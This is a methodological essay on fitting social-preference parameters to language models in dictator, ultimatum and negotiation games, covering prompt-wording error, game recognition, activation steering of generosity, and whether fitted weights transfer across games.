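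VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that the agents handled more than 500 items and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Some employees had agents based on Opus, Anthropic's larger model, and others had agents based on the smaller Haiku. Opus agents closed about two more deals on average, earned $2.68 more per item as sellers, and paid $2.45 less as buyers. The average deal was worth about $22, so each price gap was more than a tenth of that. Employees with the weaker agents did not clearly notice their disadvantage.

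A seller's agent can accept a low price because it values the buyer's gain, because it misjudges what the buyer would pay, or because it gives in too early. Only the first would show up as a higher β, so a low price alone would not show that Haiku is less loyal or more concerned about the other side. The employees were also colleagues, and some may have asked for a friendly negotiation, in which case an agent that followed the request would be generous out of loyalty.

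The market showed that agents can take instructions from real people and reach deals for them, but Anthropic did not use it to estimate α or β. To do that, Anthropic would have needed to know what each item was worth to both sides and to separate the agent's concern for the other side from its bargaining skill. It would also have needed the same models to trade for themselves, and it is unclear what that would mean with gift cards.

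In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra had more control over the values. Their participants wrote instructions for agents that negotiated over a used Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so there was $4,000 to divide. If the agents failed to agree, both sides gained nothing. Each participant wrote one prompt for a buyer and one for a seller, could test them as often as she liked, and earned a $1 bonus for every $1,000 her agents gained on average.

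Everyone had the same goal, to gain as much as possible, so a generous principal had no more reason than a selfish one to ask for a fair price. Yet the participants' traits explained about 17 percent of the variation in outcomes, and numerical summaries of their prompts explained 63 percent. Using better models made little difference. If the agents had simply pursued the goal, outcomes should have differed only through randomness in the model's answers.

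The agents never saw who had written their instructions, so these traits could affect the outcome only through the text. The abstract of *Agentic Interactions* (2026) also reports that outcomes varied at least as much as in negotiations between people, and that gender and personality sometimes predicted the opposite of what they predict in those negotiations. It calls the ability to get an agent to pursue one's goals "machine fluency". A principal who lacks this ability may get a worse price even if the agent is completely loyal.

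The outcomes clustered at zero and at an even split of the $4,000. The even splits could mean that the agents cared about fairness, with a β above 1/2, but two selfish agents with equal bargaining power would also split the money evenly, at a price of $20,000. Imas and colleagues did not estimate α or β, and prices alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

Their results also make it harder to say whose preferences a delegate's parameters describe. If a researcher fitted β to an agent's offers under one person's instructions, the estimate would reflect both the model and the writer. She could separate the two by giving several models the same prompts from many writers and fitting β with one component for the model and another for the prompt. A model's own concern for the other side would be the part of β that stays the same whoever writes the instructions.

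## How far the fitted parameters can be trusted

The standard error reported for a model's β usually measures how much the model's answers vary when a researcher repeats the same prompt. It does not account for the possibility that a different wording would give a different β, or that β describes only how the model responds to one well-known experiment.

### Sampling prompts as well as answers

Collecting more answers to one prompt gives a more precise estimate of how the model behaves under that prompt, but no information about how it would behave under a prompt someone else wrote.

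Suppose that a model's β averages 0.40 across all reasonable wordings of a game, with a standard deviation of 0.10 between wordings. In our earlier example, 100 answers at each of two prices gave a standard error of about 0.02. The table adds the error from wording.

| Design | Error from answers | Error from wording | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 wording, 100 answers per price | 0.020 | 0.100 | 0.102 |
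| 1 wording, 1,000 answers per price | 0.006 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 10 wordings, 10 answers each per price | 0.020 | 0.032 | 0.037 |
| 50 wordings, 2 answers each per price | 0.020 | 0.014 | 0.024 |

A researcher who uses only one wording would report a margin of about ±0.04, when the true margin is about ±0.20. Collecting ten times as many answers to that wording would hardly reduce the true margin, but spreading the same number of answers over 50 wordings would cut it by three quarters.

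To estimate the total error, a researcher can run the bootstrap in two stages, resampling the prompt wordings first and then the answers within each wording. But ten paraphrases by one person are probably more alike than the prompts real users write, so the resulting margin of error may still be too narrow.

A researcher measuring a delegation effect should use the same wordings in both frames, so that a phrase that raises β in both drops out of the difference. If the shift in β between frames varies by only 0.04 across wordings, the shift estimated from ten shared wordings has a standard error of about 0.031. With ten wordings for one frame and ten unrelated ones for the other, the standard error is 0.053.

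### What rewording does to gifts

*Benevolent Dictators?* comes close to this design. It gave each of eight models ten neutral, hand-written versions of a dictator prompt and ran each version ten times. It then varied the system prompt, the amount and the unit one at a time. The eight system prompts included an empty one, short ones such as "You are a helpful assistant", and four long ones used for DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini.

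Most models usually split the money evenly whatever the researchers changed, and DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3 Haiku rarely did anything else. But the share Gemini 2.0 Flash kept varied greatly with small changes in phrasing, and it gave away far more when the prompt said "BTC" instead of "Bitcoin". An even split puts β above 1/2 under the linear formula, so one wording might have been enough to show that Claude 3 Haiku's β is above 1/2. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, a β estimated from one wording would be a poor guide to its β under another.

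The short system prompts had little effect on most models. DeepSeek's long prompt made DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3 70B more generous. Grok's long prompt did the same for the last three, while Claude's had little effect. The paper also lists Llama among the models whose splits did not change significantly, so the effect on Llama is unclear. Companies usually place long prompts like these before a user's request, so an estimate from a model tested without one may not describe the product that people use as their agent.

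Some of the variation may come from the measurement. Each model answered in free text and then converted its own answer into numbers. A model that sometimes confused the share it kept with the share it gave would look erratic even if its decisions were consistent.

Ma (2024), in *Can Machines Think Like Humans?*, varied the models' personas and the framing of dictator games, and compared models within one family, between families, and with people. Giving a model a human identity did not make it behave like a human. How closely it matched people depended on the model and the prompt, in no clear pattern. Because wording does not affect all models in the same way, researchers cannot easily correct for it.

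Even the placement of a persona description can change how much a model gives. Cook and colleagues put their descriptions either in the system prompt or in the user's message, and collected about 25,000 answers from each of seven models. The placement alone changed Gemma 3's average gift by 18.5 percentage points and the other six models' by three points or less.

### When the model knows the experiment

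Many papers and textbooks describe the dictator and ultimatum games, and models have probably seen many of them in training. Cook and colleagues found that models often referred to this literature when explaining their offers. Gemma 3 justified its offers of nothing by describing what a rational player does against another rational player, much as a student would in an exam. In an earlier study they cite, Lorè and Heydari found that more advanced models often recognised the type of game and recalled the theoretically correct strategy.

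An offer made in this way shows what the model remembers about the game, and it could change when the model no longer recognises the game. The disguised games of Cook and colleagues help test this. In a more technical version of the yen sale, a currency trader can offer an institutional buyer a position worth $100,000 at a discount, and receives the full $100,000 at market rates if the buyer refuses.

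Across models, offers generally moved towards zero as the disguise became more technical and the other party more anonymous. The models' written reasoning suggests that the disguise works at least partly by making them less likely to draw on the academic literature. Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick both offered nothing to the institutional buyer. But the disguise may have had no effect on these two models, because the prompt asks what the trader should choose, which makes the model something like an advisor, and both had already recommended offers of only 1 or 2 percent when advising Player A.

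The lower offers could also have a cause other than recognition. People give less when the recipient is more distant from them, and nobody expects a trader to give money away to an institution. A player with a stable sense of what each situation calls for would therefore share in the first game and not in the second. Cook and colleagues do not try to separate the two explanations. They also report finding their disguises through substantial trial and error, so these prompts may show larger shifts than randomly chosen disguises would.

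Varying the price of giving would also help here. A model that offers half because it has memorised that people do should keep offering half at any price. GPT-3.5's choices changed with the price, so a memorised split alone doesn't explain them.

Researchers disagree about whether to hide the experiment from the model. Cook and colleagues describe an argument by Gui and Toubia that the prompt should tell the model what differs between the treatments, because otherwise it may behave inconsistently across them. A delegation prompt could easily cause this problem, since a model told only that it acts for a client may assume that the sums are large or that the other side also has an agent, and respond to those assumptions instead of to its role.

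### Changing gifts from inside the model

With open-weight models, researchers can also change the answer without changing the prompt. Cook and colleagues did this with control vectors, which are directions added to a model's internal activations. To find one, they ran the model on pairs of currency-trading prompts that differed in a few words, such as "You are a rationally optimizing agent" and "You are a fair and equitable agent", and took the difference in activations. A coefficient set how strongly they pushed the model in that direction.

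Pushing the models towards self-interest moved their gifts in the ordinary dictator game towards zero, and pushing them the other way moved gifts towards half. Even Gemma 3 made more equal offers when the push was extreme. Since the vector came from one version of the game and worked in another, the models seem to use some of the same internal processing for both. The technique was less reliable for changing how patient the models were in a job-search task. It worked on Phi 4 but had no effect on Gemma 3.

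Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, looked for the components of Llama 3.1 8B that produce altruistic behaviour. They used sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of them active at a time. Many features correspond to a recognisable idea. The model gave away 49.1 percent of the money when the prompt began "You are a generous decision maker", 22.1 percent when "selfish" replaced "generous", and 46.4 percent when the prompt used neither word.

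They repeated the comparison with eight variations in wording and amount, and kept features that separated generous from selfish prompts in the same direction every time. The 2,048 strongest made up 0.024 percent of all the features. They then sorted these 2,048 by the other tasks in which they were active. 328 were more active in tasks that need several steps of reasoning, 327 were more active in quick judgments about things like sentiment or stereotypes, and 1,393 fell into neither group.

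To see which features affect the gift, Zhang and colleagues ran the generous prompt but replaced some features' activity with the values recorded under the selfish prompt.

| Features replaced | Fall in average gift |
|---|---|
| Multi-step reasoning | 10.3 points |
| Quick judgment | 1.0 points |
| Random selection of the unclassified features | 0.6 points |

The reasoning features alone accounted for more than a third of the 27-point gap between the two prompts. Features linked to words such as "split", "equal", "zero" and "minimal" also had large effects. Features linked to emotional words had little effect, which is weak evidence against the idea that the model gives out of something like sympathy.

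The researchers combined the two classified groups into one direction and added it to the model's activity under neutral prompts. In the trust game, the first mover's transfer rose from 16.4 percent of its money to 43.2 percent, and fell to 2.8 percent when they subtracted the direction instead. Contributions to a public good and dictator gifts at other prices moved the same way. Answers to three short numerical puzzles hardly changed, so the direction doesn't simply make the model write larger numbers.

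The ultimatum game is the best evidence that altruism is not one quantity inside the model that a single weight could measure. Adding the direction raised the proposer's offers, but it also raised the smallest offer the responder would accept. Someone who puts more weight on the other player's payoff should accept smaller offers, because a rejection costs that player money too. In Fehr and Schmidt's terms, the direction seems to raise both β and α, so it looks more like a concern for equal division than like altruism. An altruism weight fitted to both roles would have to rise for the proposer and fall for the responder.

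The method also produces a single direction by design, because the researchers add hundreds of features together. Their steering results show that this direction can change the model's gifts, but they don't establish the model's position along it without steering, or that this position is the same under every prompt.

### Do fitted weights predict other choices?

Abels and colleagues tested directly whether preferences fitted in one setting carry over to another. They used three open-weight models (Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B), and a utility function that includes the environment as well as money:

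U = {M · [(1 − A) · X + A · Y] − G · |X − Y| + N · Z}/10

X is the model's money, Y its partner's, and Z a benefit or harm to the environment. M is the weight on money, and A is the share of that weight that goes to the partner's money. G measures the dislike of a gap between the two players, and a negative G means that the model likes one. N is the weight on the environment. M, N and the size of G add up to one. If we leave out the environment and divide by M, we are back at Fehr and Schmidt's formula with

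β = G/M + A

α = G/M − A

Five more parameters describe how the model turns these weights into choices: its choice noise, how much it discounts later rounds, how often it plans only one round ahead, its tendency to repeat its last action, and how often it picks at random.

The researchers fitted all this to three social dilemmas, games in which what is best for one player is often bad for the group. Each game lasted one to five rounds. Both players received ten new tokens every round, and the prompt included the partner's rule. In the public goods game, a contributed token returns less than one token to the contributor but usually benefits the pair. In the collective-risk dilemma, both players risk losing part of what they kept if their joint contributions fall short of a threshold. In the common-pool resource dilemma, the players draw on a shared stock that can collapse. Each game had 500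 scenarios, and each model played 100 of them ten times.

The same models also completed 15 elicitation instruments, tests that ask for one-off choices between listed outcomes. Ten came from the literature, including the 39 dictator choices of Bruhin and colleagues, and five were new. The dictator estimates in earlier sections come from tasks of this kind.

When the models had no instructions about what to value, their estimated preferences differed between the two settings. The last two rows of the table give the estimates converted to Fehr and Schmidt's terms.

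| | Elicitation instruments | Social dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Partner's share of the money weight (A) | About 0.5 | Near 0 |
| Dislike of the gap (G) | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Weight on the environment (N) | High | Lower, and near 0 in the resource game |
| Implied β | About 0.5 | Near 0 |
| Implied α | About −0.5 | Near 0 |

In the elicitation tasks, all three models' choices depended on the total amount of money and hardly on who received it, but in the dilemmas they depended almost only on the model's own earnings. Abels and colleagues then used the elicitation estimates to predict choices in the last round of each game, where a choice can't affect later rounds. For every model and every game, the actual choices earned the model more than the estimates predicted, with an especially large difference for Muse Glimmer and Qwen in the public goods game.

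Poor planning therefore can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps a partner who follows a published rule seems less like a person than the recipient in a dictator task does. Araujo and Uhlig's models also treated people and machines differently. If so, the result depends less on strategy than on who the other player is.

### Following instructions across games

Abels and colleagues gave their models 24 personas, including one that cares only about its own money, one that cares only about the environment, and others that combine two or three concerns. For the 23 personas with a numerical target, the correlation between target and estimate was 0.92 in the collective-risk dilemma, 0.89 in the public goods game, 0.87 in the resource game and 0.83 in the elicitation tasks.

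| Instructed weight | Average estimate in the games | Average estimate in elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Partner's share of money weight: 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Partner's share of money weight: 1 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Money: 1 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Environment: 0 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Environment: 1 | 0.88 (public goods), 0.99 (collective risk), 0.42 (resource) | 0.95 |

Agents given extreme weights mostly play accordingly, but smaller differences in the intended weights may not show up in their play. Profiles with an intended money weight of 1/3 averaged 0.47 in the games, and those with 1/2 averaged 0.48. A principal who asks her agent to put a little more weight on money may therefore see no change in its choices.

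The researchers used all the parameters fitted in one game, unchanged, to predict choices in the other two. For comparison, they also predicted those choices by assuming that the model followed its instructions perfectly. The transferred parameters predicted the chosen action correctly at least as often, except that they did slightly worse for Qwen in transfers to the resource game and for Muse Glimmer in the transfer from the resource game to the public goods game. They also consistently gave the observed choices a higher probability. Parameters fitted in the collective-risk dilemma gave the best predictions for all three models.

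This is good evidence that the fits capture something beyond a single game, but the comparison favors the fits. The benchmark assumes that models make almost no mistakes, so it does badly whenever one does, and Abels and colleagues say that this accounts for most of its disadvantage in probability. The transferred fit also includes the noise and the habit of repeating actions, which could improve the predictions even if the preferences were wrong. Abels and colleagues made a fairer comparison within each game, keeping the instructed preferences and refitting only the five behavioral parameters. The full fit still predicted new scenarios better on all six measures.

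The successful transfers come from models given a persona, whereas the elicitation estimates failed for models without one. A persona gives a model the same instruction in every game, so part of what carries over may be the model following that instruction. Each game and persona had only one wording, so we can't estimate the wording error from these results.

### Is there a preference to estimate?

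Some researchers take sensitivity to framing as proof that language models have no preferences to estimate. They argue that a preference concerns outcomes, so a player who has one should choose the same outcome however someone describes it. Gemini 2.0 Flash chooses differently when "Bitcoin" is replaced with "BTC". In the job-search task, Cook and colleagues estimated how much weight models put on future income, on a scale from 0 to 1. Describing the task as a job search instead of the sale of a financial asset raised the weight by 0.46 for Mistral Small 3.1 and lowered it by 0.38 for Phi 4. If the description has that much influence, the fitted number seems to reflect the prompt rather than the model.

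Human parameters also depend on context. People's average α is 0.27 in dictator experiments and 0.73 in strategic games, and dictators give less when the rules also let them take. Economists don't conclude from this that people have no social preferences. Cook and colleagues expect their patience parameter to change with the description, but would still call it a deep preference if it stayed the same when the wages and risks changed. On this view, a fit is useful if it predicts choices the researcher hasn't seen.

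Both arguments fail to separate changes that give a player a reason to share differently from changes that don't. A player with stable preferences may still treat a stranger and a trading partner differently, because it has different reasons to share with each. Replacing "Bitcoin" with "BTC" gives it no such reason, so a reaction to that change does support the sceptics. This problem is serious for Gemini 2.0 Flash but apparently small for Claude 3 Haiku, so the sceptics' conclusion can't hold equally for all models.

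Stable choices also don't guarantee that the fitted parameters can be trusted. Cook and colleagues call preferences in the dictator game consistent because the size of the pot hardly affects the split, but a model that answered "half" to every question about sharing would pass this test without weighing the payoffs.

Parameters fitted in one dilemma predicted choices in others when the models had a persona. Elicitation estimates for models without a persona did not carry over, and a β from an ordinary dictator game is that kind of estimate. The comparison with people also gives only limited support for trusting these estimates. Abels and colleagues point out that researchers trust elicitation tests for people because the scores are reliable and predict choices with real money. But Ma notes that some studies find a modest correlation between giving in dictator games and generosity in daily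 life, while others find none.

A fitted β can summarise a model's choices in one kind of task, over a stated range of prompts, so the sceptics go too far. But the defenders also need to show that β can predict how the same model will negotiate, and nobody has done that yet.

### Checks for a delegation estimate

A researcher who reports that β falls when a model acts for a principal should show readers enough to rule out the simpler explanations.

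| What to report | What would count against the estimate |
|---|---|
| A parameter recovery test with both frames | Simulated players with no shift often appear to have one |
| The shift under each wording, with the same wordings in both frames | The shift changes sign from one wording to the next |
| Gifts at several prices in both frames | The share given never changes, which a memorised rule explains just as well |
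| Answers to questions about who gets paid and what a refusal does | The model misunderstands the rules in one frame |
| A placebo prompt, as long as the delegate prompt but without a principal | β moves as much as it does under delegation |
| A disguised version of the game in both frames | The shift appears only in the textbook version |
| The model version, system prompt, temperature and number of discarded answers | She discarded many more answers in one frame than in the other |

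The researcher should also predict choices before she collects them. Suppose she fits β to gifts where each dollar given is worth $1 or $4 to the counterparty, and finds a β of 0.6 when the model plays for itself and 0.3 when it is a delegate. Apart from noise, these values imply that when each dollar given is worth $2, the model gives a third of the pot when it plays for itself and nothing as a delegate. When each dollar given is worth $3, it should give a quarter of the pot in both frames. A model that had merely learned that agents should drive a harder bargain would give less as a delegate in both cases.

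If the prediction holds at the new prices, she can try the same two values on a different game, such as a bargaining task with the same principal. If it fails, she should report a change in gifts and make no claim about β.
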